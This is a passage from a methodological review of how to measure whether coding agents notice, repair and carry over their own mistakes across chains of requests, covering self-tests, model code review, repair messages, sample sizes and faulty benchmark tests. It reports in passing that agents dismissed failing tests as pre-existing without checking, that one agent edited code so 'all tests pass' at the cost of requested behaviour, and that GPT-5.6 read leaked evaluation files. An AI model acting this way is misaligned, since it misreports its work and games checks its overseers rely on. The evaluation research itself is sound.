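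For every stage that followed a failed one, Wang and colleagues recorded whether the agent missed the earlier failure, noticed it without repairing it, or repaired it. Agents missed the failure in 94.9% of these roughly 980 stages, with rates from 90.2% for Hunyuan 4 Preview to 99.0% for Grok 4.7. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

The three judge models that labelled inherited defects also assigned these labels, but did so before seeing the hidden tests. The first author checked 180 stages blind, 60 of which followed a failure. The author agreed with the majority of the judges about awareness in 56 of those 60 stages (93.3%).

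This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If agents notice 5% of failures, a sample of 60 contains only about three that were noticed, so a labeller who answered "missed" every time would still agree in about 57 cases. Fleiss' kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.94 among the three judge models, but the models could still share errors. Anyone who repeats the study should have a person check every stage labelled as noticed, plus a sample of the rest.

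The labels are also based only on the transcript, so they would miss an agent that suspected a fault without writing about it. However, the agents' actions give little sign of unwritten suspicion. For the nine agents that ran in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was only 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing after either result.

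Few runs recovered. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a feature that passed the final tests.

### What a passing self-test is worth

Agents mostly rely on their own tests to notice mistakes. In FeatureArc, the agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so a passing run was only weak evidence that the hidden tests would pass too. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with a passing run, 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

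That fall doesn't mean that the agents' tests became less informative after a failure. Success was already much lower there, and a passing self-test raised it only slightly in either case:

| Previous stage | Hidden tests passed, all stages | Hidden tests passed when the self-test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

Self-tests can mislead because an agent often tests its own reading of the specification. In 239 stages that did not come right after a failure, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion and passed, yet the hidden tests failed. The first author examined 60 of these stages to see whether the agent could have known the behaviour that the hidden test required. A specification stated that behaviour outright in 34 cases, while it followed from the specifications in 12 and from the code the agent had received in 14. So the agents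 had tested the right features but expected the wrong results, as in code_search, where the agent misread the end position and wrote tests with the same error.

Agents also tend to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

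Cuadron and Gupta found a similar pattern in BOBA-Bench. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Silent misses occurred in 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. In a separate sample of 300 silent misses, at least 43 agents had submitted after seeing a test fail that later failed in grading too.

A failing test doesn't always point to a mistake. In a chain from the lkml project, requests 2 and 3 asked for output with no colon after a name, and Claude Fable 5 delivered it. Two old tests still expected the colon. At request 4, in a new conversation, Fable 5 saw them fail, confirmed that they had failed before its edits for that request, and added the colon so that "all tests pass". This undid what requests 2 and 3 had asked for. An evaluator who counts any reaction to a failing test as noticing a mistake would score this as a success.

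### Asking a model to review finished code

An agent working on a new request may miss its old mistakes because it isn't looking for them. Researchers can rule out this explanation with a review experiment, in which they ask a model directly whether a finished piece of work is correct.

Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. The reviewers could write and run tests, and the researchers had removed anything from the project's history that identified which model wrote the code. Both implementations in a pair come from the same request and the same model, so a reviewer can't score well just by rejecting hard requests or weak models' code.

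Counting only the mistakes a reviewer catches would reward one that rejects everything. Youden's *J* also counts the correct work it accepts:

*J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1*

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that ignores the code scores 0 however strict it is. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. Leaving aside any reviews without a decision, it therefore rejected 23.0% of the wrong implementations and accepted 92.2% of the correct ones, so its *J* is 0.230 + 0.922 − 1, or about 0.15, the highest of the ten. With equal numbers of correct and wrong implementations, it would be right about 58% of the time.

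The other models failed in two ways. The remaining Claude models, Kimi K3 and the two GLM models accepted 89% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more mistakes but rejected 42% to 58% of the correct implementations. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected 58.4% of the correct implementations and accepted 40.4% of the wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.01.

In real use, most submissions are correct, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions contain a mistake. At Opus 5.5's rates, a reviewer would reject about 12 of the 50 wrong submissions and 74 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one rejection in seven would be justified. The true proportion could be higher, because the experiment used only requests that the author sometimes got wrong, and a reviewer might raise fewer false alarms on easier ones. Some hidden tests may also require more than the specification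 does, which would keep even a perfect reviewer from reaching a *J* of 1.

Four models wrote tests from the specification before seeing any implementation, and these tests had a similar weakness. They failed 13% to 84% of the wrong implementations, depending on the model, but passed the developers' correct code in only 30% to 56% of cases.

Finding faults in an entire project seems harder still. In *PROBE* (2026), agents that audited whole repositories found fewer than 1% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A purpose-built harness raised the best result to 20.8%, but at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of these bugs. Some of the other reports described real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, so the 8.1% figure understates how often the agents were right.

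### Do models favour their own code?

For a chain of requests, the most relevant test is how a model reviews its own work. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'.

These models were therefore more lenient towards their own code by roughly 30 points, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so self-preference did not make them much better or worse at telling the two apart. They did not know who had written the code, so knowing the author can't explain the leniency. A likelier reason is that a model reads an ambiguous specification the same way each time, so code based on that reading looks right to it, but Cuadron and Gupta did not test this.

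The pattern was weaker or absent in the other seven models. Opus 5.5 clearly favoured its own wrong code, accepting 91% of it and 75% of other models'. The difference was only about 5 points for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. For the remaining four models, it was at most 5 points in either direction, and chance could explain it. But most of these reviewers accept more than 90% of all wrong code, so they have little room to favour their own.

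A GPT model catches more mistakes in another model's code than in its own, but it also rejects about half of the other model's correct work, so switching to a different reviewer doesn't solve the problem.

### One message and one chance to repair

Measuring the repair rate requires telling the agent that it made a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta restored the code and the conversation to their state just after each silent miss, then told the agent that verification of its previous submission had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one attempt at a repair and then received the next request, whether or not the repair had worked.

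| Model | Misses repaired | Next request failed, repaired code | Next request failed, unrepaired code | Next request failed, all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.4% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 8.5% | 31.1% | 22.7% |

GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 5.1% of the time after a successful repair and 28.2% of the time after an unsuccessful one. This 23-point difference can't all be attributed to the repairs, because misses were grouped by whether the agent managed to repair them, not at random. Agents are more likely to repair small faults in easy projects, where the next request may be easier too.

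A fairer comparison includes every miss in both groups. GPT-6 Astra failed 17.7% of next requests when it got the message and 28.5% when it didn't, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. For the other four models, the failure rate fell by about 6 or 7 points. These figures measure the effect of the message, which is smaller than the effect of a repair because more than half of the repairs failed.

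The same numbers give a rough idea of how much selection matters. Assume that a failed repair attempt doesn't change the agent's chances on the next request. Then the 55% of misses that GPT-6 Astra couldn't repair would also have led to failure about 28.2% of the time without the message. The overall failure rate without the message was 28.5%, so the other 45% must have led to failure about 29% of the time. With a repair, that fell to 5.1%. For the other models, the same calculation gives 21% to 31% without a repair, compared with 3% to 12% with one. The misses that agents repaired were therefore probably about as likely to lead to failure as the rest, and selection explains little of the difference in failure rates between repaired and unrepaired misses. An evaluator with the individual records can check this by looking up how the same misses turned out in the runs without a message.

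Repair rates depend heavily on the kind of failure. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), Codex wrote programs with built-in checks meant to raise an alarm if a later change broke the programs. When the researchers called it back after failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 161 of 169, even though they told it nothing about the change. Two weaker models mostly failed to make the repairs in one of the three settings. The program failures were often drastic. In one setting, a video game, the programs that Codex repaired had fallen to 5% of their original performance. By contrast, a silent miss in BOBA-Bench may affect one or two tests in an otherwise working program, so an agent can know that something is wrong and still not find it.

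### Checking every request in a chain

Cuadron and Gupta also ran whole chains in which they sent the message after every request, except the last, that left a hidden test failing. They started a new conversation for each repair and gave the agent the old specification again along with the message. The share of chains that passed every test at the end rose for all ten models, from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and its interval excluded zero for seven models.

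This gain doesn't measure the carry-over effect, because repaired requests no longer count as failures at the end of the chain, and completion would rise even if no mistake ever affected a later request. To measure how much the message protects later work, an evaluator has to compare the number of new failures at later requests with and without the message.

Strict completion changed by no more than 2.5 points in either direction, as the two-state model would predict.

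The repairs also raised the share of chains in which working behaviour broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points, although the interval excluded zero for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the new conversations, where the agent has to work out what the code does before it can fix it.

### How much the message has to say

In FeatureArc's terms, telling the agent only that something failed is L3 delegation, and telling it which behaviour failed is L2. Comparing the two helps to separate knowing that a mistake exists from knowing where it is.

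When the message listed the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46.4% of its misses instead of 30.0%, and Kimi K3 repaired 46.8% instead of 29.5%. Repeating the bare message after each failed repair also helped, but took three or four rounds to reach about the same rate. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained.

In new conversations, the difference was larger:

| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 |
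|---|---|---|
| Repaired after one bare message | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Repaired after up to four bare messages | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Repaired after one message naming the tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds that broke working behaviour, bare message | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Rounds that broke working behaviour, tests named | 12.0% | 12.6% |

The rates for the bare message are low partly because of how the starting points were chosen. They included every request after which a repairable test was failing, so a fault that had already survived several repair attempts appeared repeatedly. Naming the tests led agents to change more code, which may be why they also broke more.

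### False alarms

An outside check can also be wrong. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct submissions while GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra worked through 100 chains of requests. Each model worked in one continuous conversation, and a chain counted as complete only if every request passed after at most one repair.

| Check | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
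|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Always right | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47% | 53% |

The code still passed after about 98% of false alarms, but the risk adds up over 20 requests. False alarms were riskier in new conversations, where 3.5% to 11.4% of them broke working behaviour. When the check rejected half of all correct work in new conversations, Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 76% with a perfect check and 69% with no check.

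The agents resubmitted correct code unchanged after only about 1% of the false alarms. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study with planted defects, agents that reviewed a change without any defect usually edited it anyway. An edit after a warning is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found a mistake. An evaluator needs to include some false alarms to measure how often the agent edits correct code.

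The first version of this experiment also had a leak, because the test software stored the schedule of false alarms in files that the agents could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of those files in 13 to 19 of every 100 attempts. It left its code unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms in that version, compared with 1.4% after Cuadron and Gupta moved the files out of reach. The first version therefore made GPT-5.6 seem better at recognising its own correct work than it was.

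### Faults that only a later fix reveals

Hidden tests written for a request can't catch every fault in the resulting code. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the faults that such tests miss. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, human developers made a change that passed its tests but introduced a defect, and a second change fixed the defect, typically about three months later.

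In one pair, a developer changed how pytest, a Python testing tool, recognises a virtual environment, which is a folder that holds a project's own copy of its libraries. The new version looked for a standard marker file. Environments made with the conda package manager didn't have that file, so pytest began collecting tests from installed libraries. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

The agent receives only the first task. The evaluator then runs the tests from both the first task and the later fix on the agent's code. Across eleven models, agents passed the first set of tests on 60.7% of tasks on average, but passed both sets on only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed both sets on 24.5%.

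The models mostly had trouble anticipating the defect. Five of them fixed 91.2% of the cases when given a description of the defect and the developers' code that contained it, but they avoided the defect in only 19.9% when completing the original task. In one task, a library ended up reading a Python generator twice, although generators yield their values only once. All eleven models missed the problem, which the developers fixed with a single line.

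Asking for more care helped some models, at a price:

| Model | Setting | Passed the original task | Also avoided the later defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary prompt | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Prompt to consider unstated edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Review of its own finished work | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Opus 5 | Ordinary prompt | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Prompt to consider unstated edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
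| | Review of its own finished work | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ordinary prompt | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| | Prompt to consider unstated edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| | Review of its own finished work | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more defects, but it also broke some correct solutions. The figures don't measure how often agents leave such defects in ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues chose only tasks where human developers had made a mistake and their reviewers had missed it.

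Foresight-SWE measures how often agents create latent faults, but it can't show whether those faults spread into later work. Each agent gets only one task, starting from the developers' code, and the benchmark uses the later fix only for extra tests. To measure spread, an evaluator would have to add a second request that relies on the faulty behaviour, then issue it on two versions of the agent's code, one with the fault and one with the fault repaired.

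The results still matter for experiments on chains because they show that code can pass its hidden tests while containing a serious fault. Some of the states counted as sound in BOBA-Bench probably contain such faults too. If those faults harm later requests, a comparison between "broken" and "sound" code will understate the carry-over effect.

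## Choosing the sample size and checking for faulty tests

A matched comparison can mislead even if the evaluator follows the procedure exactly. With too few starting points, chance can hide a real carry-over effect or produce a false one. A faulty hidden test can also produce a false effect, regardless of sample size.

### A worked sample size

Suppose an evaluator expects an agent to fail 28% of requests on broken code and 13% on sound code, roughly the rates Cuadron and Gupta found for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The number of attempts needed on each version of the code is:

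*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The term in square brackets measures how much single attempts vary. With *p*₁ = 0.28 and *p*₂ = 0.13, the result is 7.84 × 0.3147 / 0.0225, or about 110 attempts on each version. Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a rise from 13% to 20.5% would take about 385 attempts on each version. In a matched comparison, every broken starting point has a sound counterpart, so 110 starting points provide both versions.

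Pairing can reduce the number of starting points needed. Some requests are hard on any code, so an agent tends to fail them on both versions, and those pairs add nothing to the difference in failure rates. If the two results were unrelated, both attempts would fail at 3.6% of starting points (0.28 × 0.13). If shared difficulty raises that to 8%, about 79 starting points are enough. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can simulate this correlation between paired results. An evaluator who doesn't know how strong the correlation will be should plan for the larger number.

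### Starting points from the same repository

The figure of 110 assumes that the starting points are independent, but those from one repository share code, tests and often the same quirks. The intra-repository correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than starting points from different repositories) to 1 (identical). The sample has to grow by the design effect, where *m* is the average number of starting points per repository and *ρ* is the correlation:

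*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With three starting points per repository and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, and the evaluator needs 154 starting points from about 51 repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate such a correlation well, so it is sensible to try several values. A correlation of 0.1 would require 132 starting points, and 0.5 would require 220.

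In a paired design, the correlation that matters is between the paired differences within a project, as in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a project's requests are all hard, the failure rate rises on both versions and the effect cancels out, but if its mistakes do unusual damage, only one version is affected and the effect remains in the differences. That paper also shows that even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. On an exam-style benchmark with about 859 questions per subject, the median correlation was only 0.001, yet it nearly doubled the required sample. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5.

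The last step is to work out how many chains will produce 154 starting points. In the main BOBA-Bench runs, about 60% of chains broke at some request, so the evaluator needs roughly 250 chains if each broken chain supplies one starting point. More reliable agents need more chains because they make fewer mistakes to study. Claude Opus 5.5 broke 44% of its chains, which would mean running about 350, while Claude Opus 4.8 broke 71%, which would mean about 215. These figures are slightly too low because they count chains whose only failure came at the last request, which leaves no later request to test.

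### Checking the plan against BOBA-Bench

GPT-6 Astra's runs on 280 chains yielded 130 usable starting points, fewer than expected under the 60% rule. At that rate, 154 starting points would require about 330 chains, more than the benchmark contains.

For 130 independent starting points, the simple formula gives a 95% interval about 19.5 points wide. The published interval for GPT-6 Astra's matched difference is 19.1 points wide. So clustering widened the interval only a little, or pairing and the second attempt on each sound state narrowed it enough to offset the widening. BOBA-Bench averages only two chains per repository, so few repositories can have contributed three starting points.

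Overlapping starting points make the estimate less precise. Fable 5's 470 misses share only 120 developers' states, so its interval is 22.6 points wide, about as wide as 85 independent pairs would give. Reporting only the 470 misses makes the evidence look more than five times as large as it is.

Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole repositories. The evaluator draws repositories at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the starting points from each drawn repository together. The evaluator then recalculates the difference, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling individual starting points would treat five near-copies of one failure as five separate pieces of evidence. BOBA-Bench gives another reason for caution, because some chains from the same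 project overlap and 1,196 of its 5,600 requests are repeats.

This method needs a reasonable number of repositories because, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* warns, the intervals come out too narrow with only a few. SWE-Milestone draws on seven projects and SWE-Chain on nine packages, and adding more chains from the same projects would not solve the problem.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes more data than showing that it exists. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 288 pairs of states from 144 tasks and three runs per condition, which is enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. Ruling out an effect larger than 5 points would take about 1,500 effective pairs, unless pairing helps a lot. An earlier draft claimed the experiment could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, but the paper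 now says this did not follow from its own formula.

Testing many agents also creates a risk that one may show an effect by chance. On BOBA-Bench's leaderboard, 26 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, but only 17 did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### What it costs

Cuadron and Gupta estimate that model use costs an average of $9.03 per chain for GLM-5.2 and $22.03 for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, one run through all 280 chains costs about $2,500 to $6,200, and eight attempts per chain, as in the main results, would cost about $20,000 to $49,000. The estimates use public prices, assume that 98% of the input comes from a cheap cache, and exclude the cost of the machines that run the agents. They are based on runs with one continuous conversation per chain, so starting a new conversation for each request may cost more or less. Grading costs about a tenth of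 a cent per check.

Most of the money goes on running chains to find mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, 250 chains would cost about $5,500. One attempt on each version of 154 starting points would add only about $340 at the average price of $1.10 per request, or somewhat more if the reruns continue a long conversation. Several attempts per version are therefore affordable. Extra attempts average out the variation between runs but not the differences between requests, so they can't replace additional starting points.

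### How a faulty test imitates a mistake

Suppose the specification of code_search doesn't say how to order matches from different files. The developers' program sorts the files by name, and the hidden tests require that order. An agent that prints matches in the order it finds them fails request 1, even though its code meets the specification. The new JavaScript tests at request 2 require the same order, so the agent fails again when it builds on its own code. It passes when it starts from the developers' code, because that program already sorts the files. The matched comparison then records a carry-over effect even though the agent made no mistake.

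A faulty test exaggerates the effect when the developers' earlier code happens to satisfy it. If a test at request 2 instead requires something that neither program provides, the agent fails on both versions and the difference stays the same. If the only faulty test is at request 1, the evaluator labels sound code as broken, and the effect looks smaller than it is. A test that is too weak also makes the effect look smaller, because wrong code then counts as sound. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 chains with tests that exaggerate the effect, but they could recognise the pattern only where a model had tried the same request on both kinds of code.

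### Suspect tests in BOBA-Bench

A judge model, GPT-5.6, read all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts to find the cause of each. It attributed 33% of them to the benchmark, usually because a test seemed stricter than the specification. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, then reran the 1,733 cases that GPT-5.6 had attributed to the benchmark or left without a cause. It confirmed a faulty or conflicting test in 795, attributed 743 to the agent and left 195 undecided. The confirmed cases make up about 17% of all failures.

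The first judge attributed 24% of first failures and 38% of later ones to the benchmark. This pattern would appear if the benchmark had hidden requirements that the developers' earlier code satisfies, because an agent's code drifts further from the developers' as a chain goes on. Later failures may also have been harder for the judge to explain.

Cuadron and Gupta give two main arguments that the benchmark is still sound. The first is that another model or another attempt passed the same request from a correct state in 4,614 of the 4,787 cases, including 1,679 of the 1,733 doubtful ones. This shows that almost none of the tests are impossible, but the specification may still have left out details the tests required, since some attempts may have matched the developers' choice by luck or because their earlier code was already similar.

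The second argument concerns the one in five specifications that no model had solved during construction. In chains, agents passed these requests only 0.9 to 3.6 points less often than the others, so the large gap between success on single requests and success on whole chains doesn't depend on them. The small difference is strange, because every earlier attempt at these requests had failed. Models rewrote almost a quarter of all specifications after those attempts, which may partly explain it. Whatever the reason, "never solved" is a poor marker for faulty tests, and excluding these requests would not necessarily remove the faulty tests.

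Both arguments concern the benchmark as a whole, whereas GPT-6 Astra's matched difference of 15 points comes from 130 particular misses. In a rough worst case, 17% of the agent's failures after a miss came from faulty tests, and all of those attempts would have passed on the developers' code. About 5 points of the 28.5% failure rate would then be false, and the difference would shrink from 15 points to about 10. With the first judge's unconfirmed figure for GPT-6 Astra, 41%, it would shrink to about 3. The second judge attributed many of those suspected cases to agents, so 10 is the more plausible lower figure. A direct check would be to repeat the comparison after excluding every starting point where either request has a suspect test.

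Tests that fail at random are a much smaller problem. Only 60 of the 4,787 failures involved a test that passed when the evaluators reran it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Other benchmarks built from project histories have similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents then investigated each flagged task in its own repository, and a researcher made the final judgment, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1% of all 731) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it. *SWE-Bench Pro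 is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The faults included tests that enforce unstated details, instructions that omit requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Overly strict tests matter most when comparing human and agent code. CodeThread's largest gap came from this benchmark, so part of that gap may reflect tests that favour the developers' version.

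Tests written by hand for an evaluation seem to be much better than tests inherited from developers' changes. Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang and colleagues in which a judge disagreed with the hand-written tests in 1.4% of cases and with the inherited tests in 32.4%. Evaluators who rely on inherited tests should at least run several models on each task and read the failures before the main experiment. Wang and colleagues excluded seven of their 100 candidate tasks this way, five because the tests for the whole feature required unspecified behaviour.

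### Repositories the model remembers

A model whose training data included a project may have memorized details that the specification leaves out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) found that models were more likely to pass a problem's underspecified tests if the problem was in their training data. Memorization could also distort a matched comparison, because a model that has memorized the developers' next change can apply it more easily to the developers' code than to its own. The carry-over effect would then look larger than it is.

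Nearly all BOBA-Bench requests are older than the models' training data. To test for memorisation, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of a block of changed code and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19% of the blocks almost word for word, Fable 5 reproduced 15% and Claude Opus 5 reproduced 14%. None of the GPT, GLM or Kimi models exceeded 2%.

The Claude models did not clearly complete more chains in the repositories they remembered, though the intervals are wide. For Opus 5.5, the difference was −4.6 points, with an interval from −17.6 to 7.9. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 remembered almost nothing, yet had larger matched differences than Fable 5, so memory is unlikely to explain their results.

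### Judges, harnesses and missing runs

Model judges are less reliable at explaining failures than at answering simpler questions. When GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 labelled the same 275 BOBA-Bench failures, they chose the same cause, out of 17, in 55% of cases (kappa 0.47). The three judges in FeatureArc reached kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 on labels with only a few options, such as whether an earlier defect had contributed. Percentages for detailed causes are therefore rough estimates, and evaluators should use tests wherever tests can determine the answer. For the share of regressions among first failures, the judge's figure of 44.0% happens to be close to the 44.4% from the test results.

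The choice of harness can change results more than the effect under study does. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 chains in three harnesses besides the original. No model completed more chains than it had in the original harness, and GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in Codex CLI. Its regression rate rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%, depending on the harness. GPT-5.6 did as well in the OpenHands SDK as in the original harness. These runs measured chain completion, so the size of the carry-over effect in each harness is still unknown.

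The evaluator should decide in advance how to count crashes and timeouts. An outage at the model's provider has nothing to do with the code, so the evaluator can repeat the run. A timeout, however, may be part of the effect being measured. If broken code makes the tests hang, for example, excluding the run would hide some of the damage. In the main BOBA-Bench runs, only 2 to 7 of each model's 280 first attempts had no final result, and leaving them out changed completion rates by at most 1.3 points. But in an experiment with repairs, 18 of Kimi K3's runs hit a time limit. Its completion rate is 56.1% if they all count as failures and 62.5% if they all count as successes.

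With 154 starting points and one attempt per version, each missing result can move the estimated effect by up to 0.65 percentage points. If more than a few results are missing, the evaluator should report the effect twice, filling in the missing results first to make it as large as possible and then to make it as small as possible.

### What a report has to state

A reader can judge a claimed carry-over effect only if the evaluator states:

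- how the sound code was built, and whether the conversation, budget, model settings and harness were the same on both versions
- which tests count as a failure, and how inherited failures were kept out
- how many misses, distinct requests and repositories the estimate uses, with the number of attempts on each version
- the failure rate on each version and the difference, with an interval from resampling whole repositories
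- the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and which choices were fixed before the runs began
- how the hidden tests were checked, and the result without the suspect ones
- how many runs crashed or timed out on each version, and how they were counted
- whether the model may have seen the repositories in training
- how well the judges agreed, if any part of the claim depends on their labels
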